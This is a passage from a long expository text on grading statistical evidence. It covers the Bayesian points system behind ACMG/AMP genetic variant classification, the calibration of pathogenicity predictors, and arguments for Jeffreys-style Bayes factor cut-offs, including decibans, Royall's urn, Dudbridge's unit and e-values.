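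One strong and one moderate criterion make a variant likely pathogenic, and a laboratory can replace the moderate criterion with two supporting ones, or the strong criterion with two moderate ones. These substitutions suggest that two criteria of one strength equal one of the next. If so, and if the ratios for independent criteria multiply, the ratio for each class must be the square of the ratio for the class below. Tavtigian and colleagues tried a range of exponents by computer. With an exponent of 2, seventeen pairs of rules gave identical results, and no other value they tried produced more than one such pair.

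If s is the ratio for supporting evidence, the ratio is s² for moderate evidence, s⁴ for strong evidence and s⁸ for very strong evidence. Under five of the six rules for "likely pathogenic", the ratios multiply to exactly s⁶.

A prior probability of 0.10 means odds of 1/9, and a target probability of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 81. Setting s⁶ = 81 gives s = 2.08, and repeated squaring gives the ratios for the stronger classes.

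| Strength | Power of s | Likelihood ratio | Points | Probability from a 10% prior, on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | s | 2.08 | 1 | 19% |
| Moderate | s² | 4.33 | 2 | 32% |
| Strong | s⁴ | 18.7 | 4 | 68% |
| Very strong | s⁸ | 350 | 8 | 97.5% |

The rules for "pathogenic" provide a check. A target probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a ratio of 99 × 9, or 891. Nine factors of s give a ratio of 729 and a probability of 98.8%, just short of the target, while ten give about 1,517 and 99.4%. Seven of the guideline's eight pathogenic rules reach at least ten factors.

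Tavtigian and colleagues chose a prior of 10% partly because a laboratory testing a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants in a patient, one of which is the cause. That figure was also close to the measured proportion for certain variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer. The guideline implies a prior of at least 10%, because a variant with no evidence either way is "uncertain", a class that covers probabilities from 10% to 90%.

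Other numbers would have met the two "likely" targets. With a prior of exactly 25%, the four classes could be as low as 1.73, 3, 9 and 81. The published classes meet both targets for priors from 10% to 32%. Below 10%, a total of s⁶ doesn't reach 90%, and above 32%, two supporting criteria against pathogenicity don't bring the probability below 10%.

The derivation shows what the criteria need to be worth but does not measure their actual worth. The figure of 18.7, for example, did not come from counting how much more often a new mutation appears in a child when it is harmful than when it is harmless. Tavtigian and colleagues proposed testing the assigned values against data as a next step.

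### Points, and the prior inside them

Every class is a whole power of s, so exponents can be added instead of multiplying ratios. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) gives the classes 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, with negative points for evidence against pathogenicity. Points are the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to base 2.08, so each point equals 3.2 decibans and roughly doubles the odds. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* (2024) uses the same logarithm to convert measured ratios directly into points. A ratio of 9 equals 3 points, which matches none of the original classes.

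A total of 10 or more points means pathogenic and 6 to 9 means likely pathogenic. The benign boundaries vary. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, counts −1 to −6 as likely benign and −7 or below as benign. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* requires −2 for likely benign. A talk by Laner (2026) puts benign at −4 or below. Most of the gap between −4 and −7 comes from the target probability. From a 10% prior, −4 points bring the probability below 1%, while getting below 0.1% takes −7.

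A point total doesn't show the prior probability used to set the scale. Six points multiply the odds by 81 whatever the prior, but they lead to a probability of 90% only when the prior is 10%. With a prior of 1%, the posterior odds are 81/99, or 0.82, and the probability is 45%.

| Prior probability | After 6 points ("likely pathogenic") | After 10 points ("pathogenic") | Points needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
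| 1% | 45% | 93.9% | 10 |
| 4.41% | 79% | 98.6% | 8 |
| 10% | 90% | 99.4% | 6 |
| 25% | 96% | 99.8% | 5 |

Low priors occur in practice. Richards and colleagues warned that most variants a laboratory finds by chance, in genes unrelated to the reason for testing, have a low probability of being pathogenic. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system* lists the "locked in" range of priors and users' inability to see the underlying Bayesian reasoning as weaknesses of points.

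Points also make it easy to see the two combinations that Tavtigian and colleagues found inconsistent. The guideline calls a variant with two strong criteria pathogenic, but these add up to only 8 points, a probability of 97.5%. A variant with one very strong and one moderate criterion has 10 points, a probability of 99.4%, but the guideline calls it only likely pathogenic. If two supporting criteria replace the moderate one, the total is still 10, but the guideline calls the variant pathogenic. No choice of prior and class values made all the rules consistent.

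Tavtigian and colleagues worried more about the rule that two strong criteria are enough to call a variant pathogenic, because calling a variant pathogenic too readily is more likely to cause a serious clinical error than cautiously calling it only "likely pathogenic". Adding one moderate criterion would bring the total to 10. They also accepted adding one supporting criterion instead, which gives a probability of 98.8%, as close enough to the target.

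Points also change the classification when evidence conflicts. The 2015 rules default to "uncertain" for a variant with contradictory evidence and don't specify how strong the contradiction must be. With points, two strong criteria for pathogenicity and one supporting criterion against it total 7, a 95% probability of pathogenicity, so the variant is still likely pathogenic. If the opposing criterion is strong, the total falls to 4, or 68%, and the variant is uncertain.

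Using points instead of the original rules has a modest practical effect. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (2026) reassessed 6,606 variants this way, and 299 (4.5%) changed class. Of the 1,773 variants classified as pathogenic under the original rules, 79 became likely pathogenic and 43 became uncertain.

### Calibrating computer predictors

Many programs predict whether a missense variant, which changes one building block of a protein, will cause disease. Under the 2015 guideline, their predictions counted only as supporting evidence, and only if several programs agreed. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) replaced this rule with measured likelihood ratios for 13 programs.

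They first estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in known disease genes in a large population database were pathogenic, and used this as the prior. Reaching 90% from this prior takes more evidence, so the likelihood ratios required for the four classes rose to 2.41, 5.79, 33.5 and 1,124.

To get a ratio for each possible score, Pejaver and colleagues moved a narrow window along the scale and compared how often known pathogenic and known benign variants had scores inside it. Grouping every variant above a cut-off would have given the same ratio to a score that barely passed and to the highest possible score. The 11,834 known variants came from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories deposit their classifications, and each window had to contain at least 100 of them. The researchers removed variants that the programs' developers had used for training, since a program would perform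 unfairly well on those.

The result for REVEL, a program that combines the outputs of several others, looks like this:

| REVEL score | Evidence | Ratio required | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.932 or above | strong, pathogenic | 33.5 | +4 |
| 0.773 to 0.932 | moderate, pathogenic | 5.79 | +2 |
| 0.644 to 0.773 | supporting, pathogenic | 2.41 | +1 |
| 0.290 to 0.644 | none | | 0 |
| 0.183 to 0.290 | supporting, benign | 1/2.41 | −1 |
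| 0.016 to 0.183 | moderate, benign | 1/5.79 | −2 |
| 0.003 to 0.016 | strong, benign | 1/33.5 | −4 |
| 0.003 or below | very strong, benign | 1/1,124 | −8 |

Three other programs could also provide strong evidence of pathogenicity, so the old limit of "supporting" had undervalued the best predictors. It had also given too much weight to older programs as laboratories used them. At the cut-offs their developers recommended, the popular programs SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD did not provide even supporting evidence, alone or in combination. CADD's recommended cut-off of 20 fell in the range that counts as supporting evidence that a variant is benign. At that cut-off, CADD classed 65% of the rare variants in the population database as damaging, although only an estimated 4.41% are pathogenic.

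Pejaver and colleagues checked their score ranges on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later. The ratios met the requirement for every program and class, except one program, which fell marginally short for moderate evidence. This supports the ranges well, though laboratories may have used similar predictions when they classified some of those variants.

Researchers now apply the method to newer machine-learning models, though not always with the same class boundaries. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) calibrates its own model alongside AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, and ESM1b, a language model trained on protein sequences. The paper uses the 10% prior and the value of 350, so a score with a ratio of 20 is strong evidence there but would be only moderate under the 4.41% prior.

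Thresholds may also need to differ from gene to gene. For BRCA1, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* (2025) found that AlphaMissense scores of 0.75 or above have a likelihood ratio of about 7 for pathogenicity, and scores of 0.65 or below about 1/7.5. Both ratios count as moderate evidence, and only 5% of variants fell between the two cutoffs. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) examines which classifications change when thresholds fitted to single genes replace the genome-wide ones and all other evidence about each variant stays fixed.

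A program that predicts the effects of variants can provide strong evidence even if its predictions fit the measurements poorly. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of blind tests of such programs. In one, teams predicted how active an enzyme would be with each of 163 variants, and the best predictions explained only 16% of the variation in the measurements. But for a leading method, a predicted activity below 11% of normal was strong evidence of pathogenicity, because few harmless variants received such a low prediction.

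A laboratory should count only one predictor, because in the same tests the leading programs correlated with each other at 0.6 to 0.9, almost always more closely than with the experiments.

### Using the lower bound

A measured ratio is an estimate, and calibration studies often have few variants at the extremes, so Pejaver and colleagues assigned classes by the lower confidence bound of the ratio. They redrew their data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the ratio each time to find a bound that the true ratio should exceed with 95% confidence. A score counted as strong evidence only if this bound was at least 33.5 for that score and all higher ones. They used the upper bound in the same way for evidence that a variant is benign.

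The class then depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the ratio. The smoking history described earlier had a ratio of 20.4, which would be strong on the standard genetic scale. But its 95% interval started at about 5, so the finding is only moderate when classed by its lower bound.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative thresholds for variant enrichment in 13,845 cases*, applied the rule to a criterion rated strong in the 2015 guideline. A variant meets this criterion if the odds of carrying it are more than five times as high in patients as in healthy people (an odds ratio above 5) and the confidence interval for that ratio excludes 1. The data came from 13,845 Chinese patients with hearing loss and 6,570 people with normal hearing.

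Liu and colleagues recalculated the classes from the share of pathogenic variants in each of three subsets of their data. Among variants that were relatively common in patients and also present in the healthy group, 80 of 598 (13.4%) were pathogenic.

| Group of variants | Prior | Supporting | Moderate | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner in patients, also in healthy people | 13.4% | 1.97 | 3.87 | 15.0 | 225 |
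| Rarer in patients, also in healthy people | 9.3% | 2.11 | 4.44 | 19.7 | 387 |
| Found only in patients | 28.5% | 2.11 | 4.46 | 19.9 | 397 |

A higher prior reduces the evidence needed to reach the 90% target, and in the last row a "very strong" value of about 64 would be enough. But two strong benign criteria must also bring the probability below 0.1%, and from 28.5% that takes a "very strong" value of about 398. The benign target therefore appears to have determined the classes in that row.

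In the first group, the criterion picked out 50 of the 80 pathogenic variants and 14 of the 518 others. The likelihood ratio is 0.625/0.027, or 23.1, which is above the 15.0 required for strong evidence. But its lower bound was 14.0, so Liu and colleagues graded the criterion as moderate. Raising the odds-ratio cut-off from 5 to 6 increased the lower bound to 16.2 and raised the grade to strong.

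This narrow miss depends on the type of bound. 14.0 is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. A one-sided 95% bound, the kind Pejaver and colleagues used, would be roughly 15, right at the boundary.

The priors are also open to question because they are the proportions left after Liu and colleagues removed uncertain variants that leaned towards pathogenic and counted those that leaned towards benign as non-pathogenic. A laboratory doesn't know which of these groups a new variant belongs to. The population estimate of 4.41% by Pejaver and colleagues is closer to what a prior should be, although it describes people in general, and the rate is probably higher among patients referred for testing.

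Scoring findings by their lower bounds can make the final probability much too low when a laboratory combines several of them. Suppose two independent findings each have a ratio of 23.1 and a lower bound of 14.0. Each earns 2 points on the standard scale, and the total of 4 raises a 10% prior to 68%. Multiplying the ratios themselves raises it to 98%. Using lower bounds makes sense if false alarms are the worse error, as Tavtigian and colleagues believed, but the resulting probability is a deliberately low estimate.

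Overlapping evidence has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues found that their count of patients carrying a variant was closely associated with another criterion, which credits a variant for appearing alongside a known pathogenic one, and they advised caution in using both. *OtoVCE* (2026), a hearing-loss tool that adds a language model to the rules, keeps the 10% prior and still treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but caps the total from computer predictions.

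### The revision under way

The professional bodies have now accepted the points system they rejected in 2015. They are preparing version 4.0 of the standards with the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen, a US-funded programme that curates evidence about genes. According to ACMG (2025), the new version keeps the five classes and adds a points-based framework built on a Bayesian approach.

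*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, a 2026 conference poster by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports a trial in which 30 variants received an average of 26 classifications each. When the classes were merged into three (pathogenic, uncertain and benign), more than 90% of classifications agreed for 28 of the 30 variants. The trial also split "uncertain" into high, middle and low, which is useful because the probability that a variant in that class is pathogenic ranges from 10% to 81%, assuming the standard prior.

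Participants sometimes agreed on which class the system produced but disagreed with that class. For four variants, more than a fifth of participants objected to the class, and three of the four were "likely benign" on the basis of a single negative point. For two of those three, 42% objected. A variant with no evidence starts at a 10% probability of being pathogenic, exactly on the boundary of "likely benign", so one supporting benign criterion lowers it to 5% and puts it in that class. The participants may reasonably have wanted more than a likelihood ratio of 2 before reassuring a patient.

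Biesecker and colleagues expected another trial, open to all laboratories, to start in March 2026. ClinGen says the version 4.0 calculator is for testing a draft and not for clinical use. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes to how the calculator computes points as late as 23 July 2026.

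## Attempts to justify the cut-offs

Geneticists could calculate their classes because they had already chosen a prior and a target probability. Jeffreys' grades and the scales based on them are meant for readers with many different priors and targets, so their cut-offs need a different justification. A full justification would explain the spacing between the cut-offs, the value at which a class such as "strong" begins, and the name of the class. The arguments so far have been based on perception, a simple reference experiment, the form of Bayes' theorem, and error rates.

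### The smallest change a person can notice

Good thought a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive, by analogy with the decibel, which is about the smallest difference in loudness people can hear. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which moves a probability from 50% to 56%, from 90% to 92%, or from 99% to 99.2%.

The analogy assumes that people respond to ratios of odds as they respond to ratios of sound intensity, so that a deciban feels equally large whatever the starting odds. Good offered no experiment to support this. One deciban can move a probability from 50% to 56%, which is easy to imagine noticing, or from 99% to 99.2%, which is harder to notice even though it cuts the chance of being wrong from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125.

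Good's work on Banburismus probably influenced his sense of the unit. The codebreakers at first wrote each weight of evidence to a tenth of a deciban, such as 3.6. Good persuaded them to use whole numbers of half-decibans, so that 3.6 became 7, which saved a great deal of writing and eyestrain. Rounding to the nearest half-deciban changes a likelihood ratio by at most 6%, so there is good reason not to record evidence more finely, but that reason has as much to do with saving clerical work as with what people can perceive.

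If Good was right, twenty noticeable steps separate a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 100, far more than the four or five classes on most scales. His unit, the deciban, therefore cannot settle where a class should begin, though it shows which differences are too small to matter. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an example from process tracing, a method for testing explanations of single cases. Citing Kass and Raftery, it calls 20 a conventional threshold for strong evidence. A hypothesis passes if its Bayes factor is at least 20 when each version of the rival hypothesis has equal weight, and still above 1 under the least favourable weights. The paper's running example passes, with Bayes factors of 20.67 and 2.73. But 20.67 exceeds 20 by only 0.14 decibans, about a seventh of the smallest change Good thought anyone could notice.

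### Steps of three or four

Hearing that one tone is louder than another is easier than judging how loud a single tone is, and grading a single result is more like judging a single tone. People seem to make such judgements only in large steps. Hobbs (2023), in *Half Orders of Magnitude*, asks how many children there are in an average family and in an average classroom. Neither question has a good answer if the choices are 1, 10 and 100, but if 3 and 30 are added, they are obviously the answers.

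Jeffreys' half powers of ten are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a proof that such spacing is optimal might justify his choice. Hobbs and Kreinovich (2001) give two such proofs in *Optimal Choice of Granularity In Commonsense Estimation*. Their subject is crude estimates in general, such as the size of a crowd, so it is unclear whether the proofs apply to evidence.

The first proof treats an estimate a as the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The estimate covers the values from a − 3σ to a + 3σ. Because the quantity cannot be negative, Hobbs and Kreinovich require a − 6σ to be at least zero, so σ can be at most a/6. They want as few estimates as possible, so each should cover the widest range allowed. With σ = a/6, the range runs from a/2 to 3a/2, and its upper end is three times its lower end. The best classes therefore run from 1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 27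 and so on.

The step of 3 comes from the choice of three and six standard deviations. If an estimate covers c standard deviations and must stay above zero out to d, the step is (d + c)/(d − c). With d kept at 6, covering 2.5 standard deviations instead of 3 gives a step of about 2.4, and covering 4 gives a step of 5. Hobbs and Kreinovich acknowledge that a different bound would have produced a different step, so they added another proof.

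The other proof asks what happens when people add rough quantities. Suppose one room holds between 1 and 3 books and another holds between 3 and 9. The total is between 4 and 12, which could fall in the class from 3 to 9 or the class from 9 to 27. A person picks the likelier class and is sometimes wrong. For classes with a step of q, Hobbs and Kreinovich calculate the chance of error in the two cases that matter most:

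two quantities in the same class: (q − 2)² / [2(q − 1)²]

two quantities in neighbouring classes: (q + 1) / [2q(q − 1)]

As the step q grows, the chance of error rises for two quantities in the same class and falls for two in neighbouring classes. The larger of the two chances is smallest when they are equal, at a q of about 3.9, where both are 22%. The worst case is 30% for Jeffreys' step of 3.16 and 40% for a step of 10.

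Neither proof applies to likelihood ratios, because people multiply ratios instead of adding them. Suppose two independent findings each have a ratio in a known class, and the logarithm of each ratio is equally likely to lie anywhere in that class. Their product is then equally likely to fall in either of two classes, whatever the step, so no step is better than another. If the ratios themselves are spread evenly within their classes, the chance of error is 32% for a step of 3 and 17% for a step of 10, and it keeps falling as the classes widen. The best scale would then have a single enormous class. Taking logarithms does not make the proof based on normal errors work either, because a weight of evidence can be negative, so there is no longer a limit at zero.

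The remaining justification is that people are comfortable with steps of about a factor of three. This supports reporting evidence in steps like Jeffreys', but it doesn't explain why "strong" should start at 10 instead of 5 or 30.

### Royall's urn

Royall instead compared evidence with an experiment simple enough for anyone to judge. In the set-up Dudbridge describes, an experimenter draws balls from an urn, replacing each one before drawing the next. Under one hypothesis, all the balls are black, and under the other, half are black and half are white. A black ball has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so each black ball doubles the likelihood ratio. Royall called three black balls in a row, a ratio of 8, "fairly strong" evidence that all the balls are black, and five in a row, a ratio of 32, "strong" evidence.

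Any likelihood ratio then corresponds to a number of black balls, which is its weight of evidence in bits. The smoking history, with a ratio of 20.4, is equivalent to a little more than four black balls, and a DNA match with a ratio of a million is equivalent to about twenty.

*Redefine Statistical Significance Part V*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, reports informal evidence about how people react to the urn. Wagenmakers and Gronau swap the colours and ask audiences how many white marbles in a row would justify a paper rejecting the mixed urn. Most people say four, five or six, which correspond to ratios of 16, 32 and 64, and nobody has ever said two or fewer. These answers centre on Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence and suggest that few people would publish on the basis of his "fairly strong" 8.

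But whether to publish a paper is a decision, which depends on the prior odds and the cost of a mistake. Starting from even odds, four, five and six marbles give probabilities of 94%, 97% and 98.5%, so the audiences may simply want to be about 95% sure. The post also tells a version of the story in which a visitor watches women leave a sauna in a country with 100 women-only saunas and 100 mixed ones, so the prior odds are even there too.

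Etz's *Understanding Bayes* shows how much the prior odds matter. Drawing six white balls in a row from a basket gives a ratio of 64 in favour of the all-white basket. If that basket was to be used only when the king of hearts was drawn from a full pack, the prior odds were 51 to 1 against it, and six white balls raise its probability to only 56%. People who were content with five or six balls at even odds would presumably want several more here, though each ball still provides the same evidence.

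The urn itself is also an arbitrary choice. Dudbridge objects that nothing requires two colours or equal proportions, and that a single white ball wipes out all the earlier evidence for the all-black urn. Changing the proportion changes the scale:

| Share of black balls in the mixed urn | Ratio from one black ball | Black balls needed to reach 8 | Black balls needed to reach 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
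| 10% | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 33% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 20 | 33 |

If the alternative to an all-black urn is one that is one third black, successive black balls give likelihood ratios of 3, 9, 27 and 81, which nearly match Lee and Wagenmakers' cut-offs. Royall's benchmarks would have more support if people asked for about thirty black balls when the alternative was 90% black, and for only two when it was 10% black. If they asked for about five in every case, they would be responding to the length of the run rather than the strength of the evidence. Wagenmakers and Gronau report answers only for the half-and-half urn, so we can't tell from them which of these people would do.

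### Dudbridge's unit

Dudbridge wanted a scale that did not rely on anyone's experience and looked for one in Bayes' theorem. Evidence adds to the log odds l, and the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−l)) follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against l. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), the same multiplier that limits McGee's rule. It is greatest at a probability of 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

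Dudbridge's idea is that a weak belief is one that evidence changes easily and a strong belief is one that it does not. The slope falls smoothly, so no point on the curve separates the two sharply. Dudbridge therefore chose the point at which the slope is falling fastest. The derivation takes three steps:

- The slope changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).
- That rate is most extreme where its own derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²), equals zero.
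- Solving 1 − 6p + 6p² = 0 gives p = ½(1 ± 1/√3), or 21.1% and 78.9%.

Beliefs between 50% and 78.9% are "weaker" and those above 78.9% are "stronger", with matching names for disbelief below 50%. One unit of evidence is the smallest likelihood ratio that turns every weaker belief into a stronger one. A belief barely above 50%, with odds of about 1, needs the largest ratio. The odds at 78.9% are 2 + √3, or about 3.73, so the unit is about 3.73.

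Each further unit is another multiplication by 3.73. Dudbridge's "much stronger belief" begins two units from even odds, and the later categories follow the same pattern.

| Units | Likelihood ratio | Dudbridge's round figure | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 4 | 78.9% |
| 2 | 13.9 | 15 | 93.3% |
| 3 | 52.0 | 50 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 194 | 200 | 99.5% |

*Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (Dudbridge, 2023) pairs its scale with a method that estimates the parameter prior from the data, to avoid choosing it subjectively. Grading the resulting Bayes factor on a scale drawn from someone's experience would reintroduce subjectivity.

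The calculation is correct, but the result depends on measuring belief as a probability, which Dudbridge states as an assumption. On the log-odds scale, a given amount of evidence has the same effect everywhere, so there is no point at which its effect falls fastest. On the odds scale, the effect keeps growing as the odds rise. On other scales, the effect falls fastest at a different point. For example, statisticians often transform a proportion p to arcsin √p, because the sampling error is then about the same size at every value of p. Repeating Dudbridge's calculation on that scale gives a unit of 3 + 2√2, or 5.83, and the next two steps are 34 and 198.

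One argument for using probability as the unit is that people bet and plan with probabilities, and expected gains and losses are proportional to them. But this ties the unit to decisions, which also depend on the size of the gains and losses. For example, evidence that raises the chance of a dangerous disease from 5% to 10% acts far from the steep part of the probability curve, yet it could easily change the treatment.

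Even if probability is the right scale, the unit depends on two further choices. The first is to set the threshold at odds of 3.73, where the slope falls fastest. At odds of 3 and 5, the rate of fall is within 4% of this maximum, so the curve gives little reason to prefer 3.73 to either. Dudbridge calls the threshold soft for a similar reason. The second is to separate belief from disbelief at 50%. Evidence has a large effect between 21.1% and 78.9%, and crossing that whole region takes a ratio of 13.9. Defining the unit as the evidence needed to cross it would give a scale with half as many steps.

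Despite these objections, the unit is a convenient size. The next table expresses some of the earlier results in Good's, Royall's and Dudbridge's terms.

| Evidence | Ratio | Decibans | Royall's black balls | Dudbridge's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 20 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Heavy smoking | 20.4 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Haldane's primroses | 386 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Top forensic class | 1,000,000 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 10.5 |

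The last three columns are the same logarithm in different bases. Dudbridge accepts that the meaning of "weaker" and "stronger" remains subjective.

### A limit on misleading evidence

Another argument relies on how often strong evidence would turn up for a false hypothesis, rather than on what evidence feels like. Turing's rule, which SWGDAM applies to DNA likelihood ratios, limits how often this can happen. To prove this, suppose the null hypothesis is simple, so that it gives each possible outcome x a definite probability q(x). Let m(x) be the probability of x under the alternative, averaged over its parameter prior if it has one. The Bayes factor against the null is m(x)/q(x).

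If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a Bayes factor of 20 or more against it is at most 5%. To see why, let q(x) and m(x) be the probabilities of outcome x under the null and the alternative. For every outcome with a Bayes factor of at least k against the null, q(x) is at most m(x)/k. Summing over these outcomes shows that, under the null, the probability of a Bayes factor of k or more is at most 1/k, because the probabilities m(x) cannot add up to more than 1. Good set a version of this result as an exercise in his 1950 book.

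Good also proved a theorem of Turing's that explains the limit. When a hypothesis is false, the expected value of the factor in its favour is 1. For example, when a fair coin is tossed once, the factor for the false hypothesis that it has two heads is 2 after heads and 0 after tails, which averages 1. A factor that averages 1 and is never negative cannot reach 20 more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above 1.

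Royall's urn example reaches the limit exactly. If half the balls are black, the chance of drawing three black balls in a row is 1/8, and that draw gives a likelihood ratio of 8.

The limit also holds for a researcher who checks the results after every observation and stops when they look good. Consider every sequence of data in which the Bayes factor first reaches k at the last observation. For each of these sequences, q is at most m/k, as before. Each sequence ends at the first crossing, so no two can occur together, and their probabilities under m add up to at most 1. The chance that a true null ever produces a Bayes factor of k is therefore at most 1/k, however long the study runs, provided the researcher chose the parameter prior before seeing any data. By contrast, someone who tests a fair coin at the 5% significance level after every toss is certain to reject the null eventually.

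For a coin tossed up to ten times, with the even parameter prior used earlier, the actual chances are much lower than the limit:

| Cut-off | Limit, 1/k | One look, after ten tosses | A look after every toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 31.6% | 2.1% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 31.6 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Checking the Bayes factor after every toss makes a misleading value of at least 3.16 about seven times as likely, but the chance is still half the limit. The last row is zero because even ten tosses with the same result give a Bayes factor of only 93.

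The limit applies only when the null hypothesis is simple. With eight heads in ten tosses, the Bayes factor for "favours heads" against "favours tails" was 29.6, and the limit would cap the chance of a ratio at least that high at 3.4%. A fair coin, which sits on the border between those hypotheses, lands heads at least eight times in ten 5.5% of the time. The limit still holds on average over all the coins that favour tails, but it can fail for a particular coin.

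Error rates depend on the study's design as well as the cut-off. A Bayes factor cut-off of 3 wrongly flags a fair coin as biased in 2.1% of ten-toss experiments and 4.1% of twenty-toss experiments. It correctly flags a coin with an 80% chance of heads in 38% of the shorter experiments and 80% of the longer ones. *Using evidence to make decisions* examines cut-offs this way, weighing the chance of choosing the right model against the rate of false alarms.

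*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) connects error rates with Bayes factors. Before an experiment, it calculates the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one, leaving aside the prior odds, by dividing the power (the chance of rejecting the null when the alternative is true) by the false alarm rate. For a conventional study with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, these odds are 16 to 1. Once the data are in, the paper replaces them with the Bayes factor.

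The ten tosses show how the odds calculated before an experiment relate to the Bayes factor calculated after it. If the rule is to reject the fair coin when at least nine tosses agree, the false alarm rate is 22/1,024, or 2.1%, and the average power under the even parameter prior is 4/11, or 36%. The ratio of power to false alarm rate gives odds of 17 to 1. After the experiment, the Bayes factor is 9.3 for a nine-to-one split and 93 for ten tosses that agree. Among false alarms, the nine-to-one split is ten times as common, so the average Bayes factor is also 17. The odds of 17 to 1 are therefore an average over results whose Bayes factors differ by a factor of ten.

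A Bayes factor of 16 could serve as a cut-off, since it matches the odds that researchers accept when they plan a conventional study. But 16 is the ratio of 80% power to a 5% significance level, which are conventions too.

### E-values and borrowed grades

The argument from error rates extends to e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The 1/k limit follows by the same averaging argument as before. By Turing's theorem, a Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-value. If the null is composite, the expected value must be at most 1 for every parameter value the null allows, so the 29.6 for "favours heads" is not an e-value.

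*A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) describes Glenn Shafer's proposal to read an e-value as the winnings from betting against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, someone who stakes a dollar at fair odds gets a dollar back on average. Turning one dollar into twenty is therefore evidence against the null, because it would happen at most one time in twenty if the null were true.

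Researchers can also multiply e-values from successive studies, even if they ran the later study only because the earlier one looked promising. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) presents this as an important part of the case for e-values as evidence. If the null is true, the second study's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened in the first, so the product does too. For example, e-values of 4 and 5 give a product of 20, and the probability of a product at least that large under the null is still at most 5%.

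The theory therefore offers a direct way to choose a cut-off, by taking the inverse of a tolerable error rate. Yet its developers usually describe the strength of an e-value with Jeffreys's bands. *E-values* (2019) adopts all of them as a rule of thumb, from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive". *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) uses them to choose the colours in its plots. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* remarks that this step of describing strength "often still relies on heuristic evaluation".

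The borrowed labels fit the guarantee poorly. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) acknowledges that there are no universally agreed thresholds, and recommends calling an e-value above 3.16 "substantial", comparing it to a p-value below 0.05. But an e-value of 3.16 guarantees only an error rate of at most 32%. A guarantee of 5% requires an e-value of 20, which is well inside the "strong" band.

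The comparison is less strange than it sounds, because many e-values stay well below their limit, as in the coin example. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) shows that assumptions about how an e-value is distributed can justify lower thresholds for the same error rate. Jeffreys' rule is slightly too lenient for one family of distributions the paper studies and stricter than necessary for another. According to the paper, the match between Jeffreys' cut-offs and error rates can be arbitrary when the distribution is unknown.

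### What each argument settles

| Argument | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good's smallest noticeable change | A unit of about 1.26 | How many units make a class, where "strong" begins, the labels |
| Hobbs and Kreinovich's crude estimates | A spacing of 3 or 3.9 | Whether it applies to evidence, where "strong" begins, the labels |
| Royall's urn | A spacing of 2 and a physical meaning for each ratio | Which urn to use, how many balls are enough, the labels |
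| Dudbridge's curve | A spacing of 3.73, counted from a ratio of 1 | Whether to use probability, how many units are enough |
| Error rates | A starting point of 1/α for a tolerated error rate α | The error rate, the spacing, the labels |

The spacing between cut-offs has the most support. Hobbs and Kreinovich derive factors of 3 and 3.9, Dudbridge derives 3.73, and Jeffreys chose 3.16 for convenience. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because modest changes to the assumptions give derived values from about 2.4 to 5.8. Still, classes spaced by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 are fine enough to be useful and coarse enough that most people could place a result in one.

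The arguments give different cut-offs for strong evidence. Royall's benchmark is 32, and two of Dudbridge's units come to 13.9. Tolerating an error rate of 5% gives 20, and tolerating 1% gives 100. Kass and Raftery also set their cut-off for "strong" at 20, though they justified it by experience rather than by an error rate.

None of the arguments for the cut-offs justifies the verbal labels, and even Jeffreys did not apply his own labels consistently. His scale classes odds of 5.33 as "substantial" evidence, yet Wagenmakers and Gronau quote a passage in which he judged that such odds would interest a gambler but were "hardly worth more than a passing mention in a scientific paper".

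## Matching p-values to grades of evidence

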